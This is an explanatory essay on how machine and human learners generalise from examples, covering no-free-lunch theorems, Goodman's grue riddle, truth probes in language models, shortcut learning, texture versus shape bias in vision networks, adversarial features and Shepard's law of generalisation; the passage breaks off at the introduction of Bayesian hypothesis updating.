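# How learning systems generalise from examples: surface statistics and abstractions

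## Why can examples alone never settle the rule behind them?

Generalisation is the step from cases a learner has seen to cases it has not. A child who has heard "walked" and "jumped" says "climbed" without having heard it, and a spam filter sorts a message it has not seen before. Philosophers know the problem as induction, psychologists study it as concept learning, and machine learning aims to have computers do it. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three senses of generalisation: the process of building a general rule from examples, the resulting rule, and the application of that rule to new data.

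A training example is a case paired with its right answer, such as an email and the label "spam". A hypothesis is a possible rule behind the examples. Some hypotheses concern surface statistics, which are patterns that can be counted or measured in the input itself, such as which words occur together or which textures fill an image. Others concern an abstraction, which is a property or relation that many different-looking inputs share, such as sameness, truth or purpose. Both kinds can fit the same examples perfectly, so a learner's performance on those examples does not show which kind it has learned.

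### Counting the rules that fit

Abu Mostafa (2012) gives a small example in *Learning From Data*. A rule takes three yes/no inputs and gives a yes/no answer. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the eight possible cases run from 000 to 111. A rule can give either answer in each case, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. The learner receives five cases with their answers: 001, 010 and 100 get a 1, while 000 and 011 get a 0. Eight of the 256 rules fit these answers, and they differ only in their answers to the remaining three cases.

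| Unseen case | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Rule A answers 1 when exactly one input is 1, and rule B answers 1 when the number of 1s is odd. They agree on seven of the eight cases and differ at 111. On each unseen case, four of the eight rules that fit the examples answer 0 and four answer 1, so a vote among them would tie. Whatever three answers a learner guesses for the unseen cases, one of the eight rules matches all three answers, three rules match exactly two, three match exactly one, and one matches none. Even a learner that chose the hypothesis with the worst fit to the five examples would therefore face the same odds on the unseen cases.

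With n possible cases, k possible answers and m cases seen, k^(n−m) rules fit the examples. For any unseen case, k^(n−m−1) of those rules give each possible answer. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, apply this formula to a puzzle in which inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to work out where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion rules fit these examples. One is f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. Another is f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), in arithmetic that wraps round at 19, and it sends 0 to 9.

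Nearly everyone picks f(x) = x, which belongs to a small family, the straight lines, with only 361 members here. A good fit from a small family is less likely to be luck, but that doesn't help in choosing which small family to use. The strange cubic also belongs to a family of 361 rules, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that somebody tailored this family to the data, but ask what makes it look tailored when the straight lines do not, apart from the reader's existing preference for straight lines.

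When several hypotheses fit the examples equally well, something besides the examples has to make a learner prefer one of them, and this is called inductive bias. It may be an explicit assumption, a by-product of the learner's design, or, especially in people, knowledge from earlier experience that narrows the options. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) identify inductive bias by its effects, as the functions a learner tends to arrive at when it has little data.

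Cross-validation, which means holding back a few examples and testing the candidate rules on them, does not remove the need for bias. In the three-input puzzle it cannot narrow down rules A to H, because they all fit the five known cases. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) makes the general point that always choosing methods by cross-validation is itself a learning algorithm with its own bias.

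### What "no free lunch" proves

In the 1990s Wolpert and Schaffer turned this kind of counting into the "no-free-lunch" theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who predicts on each of three mornings, from the previous days alone, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Any prediction method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three, and three errors in one. Averaged over all eight, its error rate is one half, the same as flipping a coin. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

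The problem with the average is that it gives all eight histories equal weight. That assumes yesterday's oatmeal has no bearing on today's, and nobody can learn anything in a world like that. Wolpert held that users of an algorithm must justify some other weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he never justified his own, and they seem right. A weaker result needs no weighting. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. This means there is no universal learner, but not that a sensible method and its perverse opposite are equally good in the world we have.

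Real data sets look far from random. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) showed that their labels can be compressed well below their original length, which is almost impossible with random labels. They also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, even before training, when their settings are random. This bias appears to match the regularity of the data, which helps explain why learning works in practice.

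Ebtekar and colleagues argue that evolution can refine a bias but cannot produce the first one. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule from numbers to numbers, in which only those that answer correctly survive each day. If the first generation contains every possible rule in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. The same argument applies to a learner that studies which biases worked on its past problems.

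Random sampling also helps, because it lets examples make an answer probable, though not certain. Suppose a hypothesis is chosen in advance and tested on N randomly drawn cases. Abu Mostafa shows that the chance of its overall error rate differing from the rate in the sample by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²N). For a thousand cases and a margin of five percentage points, this bound is about 1.3 percent. (If a learner picks its hypothesis from M candidates after seeing the data, the bound is M times larger.) The result assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. When they do not, which is called distribution shift, Ilievski and colleagues note that there is no guarantee in the general case. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion: real learning problems always have some pattern, unlike those in the theorems, but the data may still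 not determine the right rule outside their range.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a related problem that doesn't depend on counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains it with emeralds. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and no one examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the "green" hypothesis predicts that the first emerald examined after t will be green, while the "grue" hypothesis predicts that it will be blue.

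Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words the speaker starts with. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and otherwise green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a date. Each pair of words can be defined from the other in the same way, so no test of grammar or logical form can determine which pair to generalise with.

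The riddle gives no reason to expect blue emeralds, but it shows that "carry on with the same pattern" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the terms that describe the pattern. Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. This is a plausible description of how people choose, but it is weaker as a justification because it rests on a record of past choices, and the argument about evolution applies to it as well.

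### Two rules about Paris

A learner might receive two sentences, "Paris is in France", marked true, and "Paris is in Japan", marked false. It may learn the rule "this city and this country go together" or the rule "this sentence is true", because both fit the examples.

| Sentence | City and country go together | Sentence is true |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
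| Paris is not in Japan | no | yes |
| Paris is not in France | yes | no |

More examples of the first two kinds would not help. Marks and Tegmark assembled a large set of them for *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), with one true and one false sentence for each of many world cities. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true sentences, so that sentences ending in "China", for example, would not be true more often than others. This balancing rules out "sentences that end in China are true", but it cannot rule out "city and country go together", because that rule gives the same answer as truth for every plain affirmative sentence. The bound from random sampling does not help either, since a source of affirmative sentences will never produce "Paris is not in Japan".

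A negated sentence can distinguish between rules that fit any number of affirmative sentences equally well. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) took classifiers trained only on affirmative sentences and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Some of the classifiers got the answers backwards.

### Which variable the rule is about

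Much of the evidence comes from language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in vast amounts of text. Pietsch's *Nothing New Under the Sun* describes this training as induction from particulars and stresses that variety matters more than repetition; engineers commonly delete duplicate sentences beforehand. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For each input, the network computes lists of numbers, layer by layer, and these lists are its representations of the input. One of the models that Poulis and colleagues studied has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each list. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from these representations.

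A simple form of underdetermination occurs in these models. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) points out that if two tokens always occur together in the same order, a model can treat the first, the second, or both as relevant, and nothing in the training text will correct it.

We can use a definition from Vafa and colleagues to state exactly how the two kinds of generalisation differ. Let φ be a function that assigns each input x to a state. A set of answers is consistent with φ if each answer depends on the input only through its state, so that y = g(φ(x)) for some function g. By extension, a rule is about the variable φ if it gives the same answer to any two inputs in the same state, however different they look. For one Paris rule, φ(x) is whether the city and the country go together, and for the other it is whether the sentence is true.

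A learner that generalises from surface statistics uses a variable it can compute from its input, including past input. For example, someone who knew no geography could count how often "Paris" and "France" appear in the same paragraph. Truth also depends on the world. "Strasbourg is in France" was false in 1900 and true in 1930, though the wording was the same. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well wording alone predicts truth by training classifiers only on the short runs of words in labelled sentences. On most collections of true and false statements, the classifiers performed close to chance. This shows that phrasing seldom reveals whether a statement is true, but it does not rule out a cleverer use of word statistics, because the classifiers had no larger body of text in which to count words.

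Generalising by consequences requires even more knowledge. To generalise by what follows from "Paris is in France", a learner has to know that a city in one country is not in another, and perhaps that shops in France take euros. To generalise by what an act leads to, it has to know something about causes.

Many rules lie between one that depends only on words and one that tracks truth. For example, the rule "city and country go together, but reverse the answer if the sentence contains 'not'" judges "Paris is not in Japan" correctly and still depends only on words. It fails on "It is not true that Paris is not in France", which a rule that reverses the answer once for every "not" gets right. That second rule fails on "Paris has never been in Japan". Each fix makes the rule agree with truth on more sentences, and it would be arbitrary to pick one fix as the point where the rule stopped being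 about words.

Statistical learning can produce rules about more than surface statistics, because "statistical" describes how a learner arrives at its rule, not what the rule is about. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a variable resembling truth can emerge from co-occurrence. False statements tend to appear together. In a collection of annotated news articles, two event reports from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false reports were distributed at random. A network that represents whether the first statement in a text is false can therefore predict the next one better.

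The researchers trained a very small network on artificial sequences with this property, without labelling which were true. The network first memorised the individual facts, and its representations of true and false sequences separated only later. But "true" here meant the answer that occurred most often in training for a given subject, so an error repeated often enough would have counted as true.

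Training a network to predict does not always teach it the underlying rule. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it forecast orbits accurately, even in systems outside its training data. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives from the masses and the distance. The forces were badly wrong, and the formulas that best described them changed with the sample of solar systems. This was a small, specialised network, and larger general models may do better. However, its orbit forecasts alone would have been as consistent with Kepler's ellipses as with Newton's mechanics.

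## How does generalisation from surface statistics work, and when does it fail?

A learner can predict accurately without learning the underlying law, because new cases are often similar to cases whose answers it already has. Nearest-neighbour prediction relies only on this similarity. The learner stores its examples, measures the distance from the new case to each of them, and copies the answer of the closest one. A common variant uses the most frequent answer among the k closest examples, or the average if the answers are numbers.

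Suppose a learner has to predict the squares of numbers without knowing what squaring is. It has four examples, in which 0 goes to 0, 1 to 1, 2 to 4 and 3 to 9. To predict the square of 1.4, nearest-neighbour prediction copies the answer from the nearest example, 1, and gives 1, while the true answer is 1.96. Interpolation joins neighbouring examples with a straight line or smooth curve and reads the answer off it. Since 1.4 is four tenths of the way from 1 to 2, a straight line gives the number four tenths of the way from 1 to 4, which is 2.2.

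More examples improve both methods. With examples every half unit instead of every unit, the largest error between 0 and 3 falls from 2.75 to about 1.44 for nearest neighbour, and from 0.25 to about 0.06 for straight lines. Both methods make large errors beyond the last example. For 6, nearest neighbour gives 9 and the line through the last two of the original examples gives 24, while the right answer is 36.

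Both methods assume that similar cases have similar answers. If the answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, copying an example at distance r gives an error of at most L × r. The assumption fails entirely for some rules, such as Rule B in the three-input puzzle, which gives 1 when the number of 1s is odd. Changing any one input reverses the answer, so copying an example that differs from the new case in a single input is always wrong.

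People generalise by similarity too. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) review experiments in which people learned to relate one quantity to another, as a doctor might relate the dose of a poison to the severity of the symptoms. People predicted accurately between the values they had seen. Beyond those values they were less accurate, though still well above chance. When sorting objects into categories, people tend to begin with a simple rule and to rely more on similarity to remembered examples as they see the same objects again.

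### How the number of examples grows

Nearby examples become scarce as the number of features rises. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, and a prediction is reliable only if some example is within 0.1 of the new case on every feature. With one feature, ten examples are enough, one in each tenth of the range. With two features, the learner needs an example in each of 10 × 10 = 100 squares. With three it needs 1,000 examples, and with d features it needs 10^d. Twenty features would require 10²⁰ examples, which would take about three million years to label at a million per second.

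The same problem also arises when the number of examples is fixed. If the examples are spread evenly over d features that each range from 0 to 1, a cube with sides of length s contains a share s^d of them. To contain one percent of the examples, a cube centred on a new case needs sides of length 0.01 with one feature and 0.79 with twenty. With twenty features, the nearest one percent can therefore include examples that differ from the new case by almost 0.4 on every feature.

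Only independent features count towards this growth. If the second feature is always twice the first, all the cases lie along a line and about ten examples are enough again. A colour photograph 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers, but neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Generalisation therefore depends on which features the learner uses to measure distance. Ilievski and colleagues note that methods based on stored examples can even cope with distribution shift if they have an adequate representation, meaning one in which cases that belong together lie close together.

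### A guarantee for learners that choose a rule

Many learners choose one rule from a set instead of storing their examples, and the bound from random sampling gives them a guarantee that does not require an example near every new case. Only a true error rate above the training error rate matters here, so the factor of 2 in that bound drops out. With H hypotheses and n examples, the chance that the chosen rule's true error rate is higher by more than ε is at most H × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure one is willing to accept, and solving for ε gives the standard result. With probability at least 1 − δ,

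true error − training error ≤ √[(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

For a million hypotheses, 10,000 examples and a 5 percent risk of failure, ln H is 13.8 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.00084, and the square root of that is 0.029. So, with 95 percent confidence, a rule that gets 5 percent of the training examples wrong will get at most about 7.9 percent of new cases wrong.

The gap grows slowly with the number of hypotheses, because it depends on the logarithm of that number. With a trillion hypotheses, the gap would rise from 2.9 to 3.9 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many examples.

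For large neural networks, however, this simple count gives no guarantee. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 25.6 million adjustable numbers. If each takes up 32 bits of memory, the network has 2 to the power of 819 million possible settings. Researchers often train it on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in a thousand categories. With that many examples, the formula allows a gap of about 1,500 percentage points, though no error rate can exceed 100 percent. The count gives every setting equal weight and so ignores the network's bias towards simple patterns.

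Even a tight bound applies only to new cases from the same distribution as the examples. In a hypothetical collection with equal numbers of cow and camel photographs, 95 percent of the cows stand on grass and 95 percent of the camels on sand. The rule "grass means cow" is wrong on 5 percent of these photographs, and the calculation above limits its error rate on new photographs from the same source to 7.9 percent. But in a second collection, where half of each animal's photographs show it on grass and half on sand, the same rule is wrong half the time.

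### Shortcuts

A rule like "grass means cow" uses a shortcut, a surface cue that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location or the number of white pixels (the stars were bigger) could each be used to tell them apart. A small network learned to use location. It easily sorted new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance once the stars and moons could appear in the other corners.

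Engineers usually create a test set by holding out a random part of their data. The test set then contains the same coincidences as the training set, so all three rules score perfectly on it, and a larger test set would not help. To tell the rules apart, somebody has to guess which cue the network might be using and collect pictures in which that cue no longer goes with the answer.

This is difficult because the cue can be one nobody thought of. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff placed on the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had far more of it than others. They also describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, until the experimenters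 discovered that they were smelling the paint.

Some cues are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image files leave in pixels. These traces correlate with what a picture shows. For example, photographers use longer lenses for football than for plots of land. To measure the effect of such correlations, the researchers assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 JPEG compression settings. They then trained copies of ResNet-50 on versions of ImageNet with progressively larger shares of images compressed at their category's setting.

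As that share rose, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed according to the same scheme as the training images. Someone who split such a collection at random would have seen only the rise and concluded that the network was getting better at recognising objects. The strongest associations in this experiment were far stronger than those in ImageNet itself, but the researchers also found that networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with a somewhat stronger natural association, were more sensitive to compression.

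Robot controllers can take shortcuts as well. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tested controllers that receive a camera image and a command in words. The tests paired familiar commands with camera views that had accompanied other tasks in training. One controller never completed the commanded task, and it scored 0.65 on a measure of how often a controller carries out the tasks that went with the view in training. A controller trained to predict task features that do not depend on the view completed the commanded task 58 percent of the time and scored 0.05 on the same measure.

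Geirhos and colleagues give two reasons why networks learn shortcuts. The first is that data sets make shortcuts possible, and more data of the same kind seldom removes them. The second is that shortcuts are often easier to learn than the intended rule, and the usual training objective does little to make a network learn more once a simple cue predicts the answers. Similarly, an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food may fail to learn a second cue that predicts it equally well.

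### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on surface cues in vision. It tested whether people and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, classify images by shape or by texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, ResNet-50 22.1 percent, and three other networks between 17.2 and 42.9 percent.

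One likely reason is that classifying ImageNet photographs hardly requires shape. A network that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without information about their arrangement, still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ImageNet's test photographs. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The patch network scored only 10 percent when trained and tested on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape rather than texture 81 percent of the time, so the preference for texture came largely from the training data rather than the network's design.

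In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question whether the conflicting images measured texture. They note that the "textures" also carried colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. The human participants had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and cut images into squares and shuffled the squares to disrupt shape. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts.

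| Share of normal accuracy kept | Texture reduced | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained on captioned images | 95% | 96% | 76% |

On this evidence, the older ResNet-50 depended most on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. The method also has weaknesses, because smoothing leaves some texture behind, shuffling adds false edges, and a ResNet-50 had already classified most of the test images with great confidence. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, reached a similar result using a different method. They found that many of the original conflicting images were hard for both people and networks to recognise. With all of ImageNet's categories to choose from, networks identified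 the shape in only 4 percent of the original images and the texture in 21 percent.

Kim and colleagues also object to the score, because a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent. They built a new measure and a new set of clearer images, each showing either a shape or a texture. With these, ResNet-50's texture bias was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old images. Larger models from two more recent families, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, were biased towards shape.

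The original claim about texture now looks too strong, but a model that depends on small pieces of outline is still generalising from local cues. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise the arrangement of a whole object. It uses pairs of pictures generated from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Because the pieces are identical, a model can't tell the two pictures apart by counting local cues. A model scores only if it recognises both, and guessing succeeds less than 2 percent of the time.

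The 86 models tested ranged from almost no success to nearly human scores. Two vision transformers, networks that can compare distant parts of an image directly, differed greatly in what they had learned, despite having almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76 and 75 percent). The first, trained on category labels, recognised both pictures in 24 percent of pairs. The second, SigLIP, which learned from images with captions, recognised both in 78 percent. Training on repainted images, which greatly increases the preference for shape over texture, barely changed how often models recognised both pictures.

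The order of training images can matter too. Newborns' vision is blurred, pale and low in contrast, and it improves over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that improved in the same way. This raised ResNet-50's preference for shape on the original conflicting images from 0.34 to 0.90, but reduced accuracy somewhat. A milder version reached 0.70 and slightly improved accuracy. The gradual improvement in contrast contributed most, and the same images in shuffled order worked less well.

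Another of their tests is more informative, given the doubts about the conflicting images. It uses abstract shapes hidden in the layout of natural scenes. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 9 percent of the images, and one trained in the new way identified it in 36 percent. In 2025, three general models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, scored between 12 and 21 percent even when told to look for a shape. Newer models have since replaced all three.

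### Cues that are real but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a network using a surface cue is often not making a mistake. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. They trace these examples, which many researchers had treated as glitches, to features that do predict the answer but are easy to disturb.

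Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f be any number computed from the input x, scaled to have an average of zero. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an adversary makes the most damaging allowed small change to every input. A useful feature that is not robust is fragile.

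A feature can predict the class of an image well and still be easy for an adversary to reverse. Suppose images of two classes have 10,000 pixels each. Each pixel is on average 0.03 units brighter than normal in one class and 0.03 units darker in the other, with independent random variation of about one unit. It is hard to tell the class from a single pixel. But the differences from normal add up to about +300 in one class and −300 in the other, with a random variation of only about 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of the total is right 99.9 percent of the time. If an adversary shifts every pixel by 0.06 units towards the other class, the total moves by 600 and the classifier is wrong 99.9 percent of the time, even though the shift is tiny compared with the random variation in each pixel.

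To test whether real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each image imperceptibly until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen category, then labelled it with that category. To a person, the labels looked wrong. A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for normal training.

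One objection is that the alterations may have added faint traces of features that people use too. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge an analysis by Gabriel Goh, which found that these traces could account for a small part of the accuracy. They are harder to use as an explanation for a second version of the experiment, in which the new label depended on the old one, so that every dog might be labelled a cat. The visible features were now consistently paired with the wrong label, yet the network still classified 43.7 percent of the ordinary photographs correctly.

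The explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that use no predictive features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives a rival explanation in its title. Superposition means that a network packs more features into its representations than they have room for, so the features interfere. The fragile features may also make some sense to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the label a computer would give to adversarial images, and their guesses were well above chance for most of the images.

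The relabelling experiments support the claim that using fragile features is not an error by the training objective. The objective rewards correct labels on data like the training data, and these features help to produce them. However, the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. Stojnić and colleagues assigned compression settings to ImageNet's categories, and these settings also helped to predict the labels of test images that shared them, although they had nothing to do with the objects. Accuracy on CIFAR-10's own test set therefore cannot show whether a fragile feature is a property of frogs or of how the pictures were collected.

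In either case, the problem comes more from what the learner was given than from the learner itself. Ilyas and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-10 that kept, as far as possible, only the features used by a network already trained to resist adversarial changes. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way also resisted such changes fairly well. They conclude that people who want a network to ignore fragile features have to build that preference into its training.

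### Coverage, stability and informative features

Generalisation from surface statistics needs dense coverage of unusual combinations of features as well as typical ones. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images with text. In one test, the models had to classify a car as an urban or a country type. Each image had an urban or country background and an object beside the car, such as a traffic light or a cow. These features combine to make eight groups, and each further two-way feature would double the number. They scored each model by its accuracy on its worst group, which might be country cars in a city street.

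Model size correlated with accuracy on ImageNet (0.68), but barely with worst-group accuracy on the cars (0.05). The amount of training data did correlate with worst-group accuracy (0.41). Two models with ImageNet accuracy of about 83 percent scored 86 and 31 percent on their worst groups. Filtering the data also seemed to help. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 79 percent, against 54 percent for an unfiltered collection of similar size, though the models also differed in other ways. The largest model in the study had 3.6 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much bigger general-purpose systems.

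This kind of generalisation also depends on the learner's cues keeping the same relation to the answer if the distribution changes. Where that relation is likely to change, engineers can weaken it in the training data. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three equally large sets of captioned photographs that differed in how strongly camera settings were associated with subject matter. The weaker the association, the better the networks recognised objects. In a separate experiment, randomly changing colours, blurring images and turning some grey during training made a network much less sensitive to traces of cameras and compression.

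Finally, the features have to be informative about the task, and which features are informative depends on the subject. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same type of network on different kinds of images, removing colour hurt performance most on medical images, where colour can be a sign of disease. Smoothing away texture hurt performance most on aerial and satellite images. From above, fields and residential areas differ mainly in their surface pattern, so a network that classifies them by texture is using the right feature.

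## How can a few examples pick out a general rule?

People often generalise from examples that cover only a small fraction of the possible cases. Someone who falls ill after eating one mushroom will avoid others like it, and a traveller who hears one Italian speak Italian expects the next one to speak it too. A few examples can be enough to pick out a rule if the learner's bias already makes some rules much more likely than others.

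### How far one example reaches

Ivan Pavlov trained dogs to expect food after a certain sound and found that they also salivated at other sounds, more strongly when those sounds were closer to the original. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for how such responses weaken as similarity decreases. Hong (2023), in *Universal law of generalization (1)*, follows his argument step by step. Shepard held that animals generalise even between things they can tell apart. An animal may see that a new berry differs from one it has eaten and still have to judge whether the new one is edible.

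Physical measurements are a poor guide to how similar things seem. Two notes an octave apart can seem more alike than two notes closer in pitch, and red and violet look similar although they lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. Shepard therefore worked out distances from people's own confusions. In one type of experiment, people learned a different name for each of several stimuli, such as colours. The generalisation between colours i and j is

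g = √[(p_ij × p_ji) / (p_ii × p_jj)],

where p_ij is how often people gave colour i the name of colour j. If people named each of two colours correctly 80 percent of the time and gave it the other's name 10 percent of the time, g would be 0.125. A computer then placed the colours as points in a space, so that pairs with a higher g lay closer together.

This method, called multidimensional scaling, requires only that g falls as distance grows and does not assume a particular shape for the curve. In every data set Shepard examined, the curve dropped steeply at first and then more slowly. It was roughly exponential, losing the same fraction of its height with each further unit of distance. Poth (2022), in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation*, notes that the pattern also appears in birds, fish and insects.

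Shepard explained the curve with the idea of a "consequential region". An animal eats a berry and finds it edible. It assumes that edible berries of this kind fill some region of its psychological space that includes the berry it ate, but it doesn't know the region's size or position. If the berries vary only in colour, the region is an interval on a line. If the interval has length s, the first berry is equally likely to be anywhere in it, so a second berry at distance d also falls inside with probability (s − d)/s, or zero if s is less than d.

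The animal also needs to know how likely each length is. Suppose that intervals in general have lengths with density m e^(−ms), so that short ones are more common and the average is 1/m. A long interval is more likely than a short one to include any particular berry, in proportion to its length. Among intervals that contain the first berry, the density is therefore m² s e^(−ms). Averaging over all lengths gives the chance that the second berry is edible:

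∫ m² s e^(−ms) × (s − d)/s ds = m² ∫ (s − d) e^(−ms) ds = e^(−md),

where both integrals run from d to infinity. The s in the density cancels the s in the fraction. Writing u for s − d then moves a factor of e^(−md) outside the integral, and what remains inside, u e^(−mu), integrates to 1/m².

For example, if the intervals that contain the first berry have an average length of 20 units, m is 0.1. The chance that another berry is edible is then 61 percent at a distance of 5 units, 37 percent at 10 and 14 percent at 20.

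In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan explain that the curve is exactly exponential when the animal assumes as little as possible about the sizes of regions. Other reasonable assumptions change the curve surprisingly little. If every interval were exactly 20 units long, the chance would fall in a straight line and reach zero at a distance of 20. A mixture of lengths makes the curve bend upwards, because only long intervals reach distant berries. Hong's general result is that if p(s) is the density of lengths among intervals that contain the first berry, the curve's second derivative at distance d is p(d)/d. This is never negative, so the curve never bends downwards.

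When two items differ in two features, the way those differences combine into one distance depends on the kind of feature. Size and orientation can vary independently, so their differences add up. Two shapes that differ by 3 units in size and 4 in orientation are 7 units apart. People perceive some other features, such as the lightness and saturation of a colour, as a whole. The straight-line distance fits these better, and it puts two colours that differ by 3 units in lightness and 4 in saturation 5 units apart.

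The law has exceptions. Nosofsky (1988) found that similarity in his data followed a Gaussian curve, which is almost flat close to the example. According to Hong, noise can produce this shape when the stimuli are very similar or when there is a delay before the test. Even where the law holds, it describes only how fast confidence fades with distance, not what the distance measures. An animal could generalise by colour or by something more abstract.

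### The number game

In 2001 Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended the theory to several examples. Their version, which Peterson and Griffiths (2017) summarise in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, replaces Shepard's regions with hypotheses of any kind, including sets with no spatial shape, such as the even numbers. The learner begins with a prior, P(h), which is the probability it gives to hypothesis h before it sees any examples. After the examples X, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

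P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) × P(h′).

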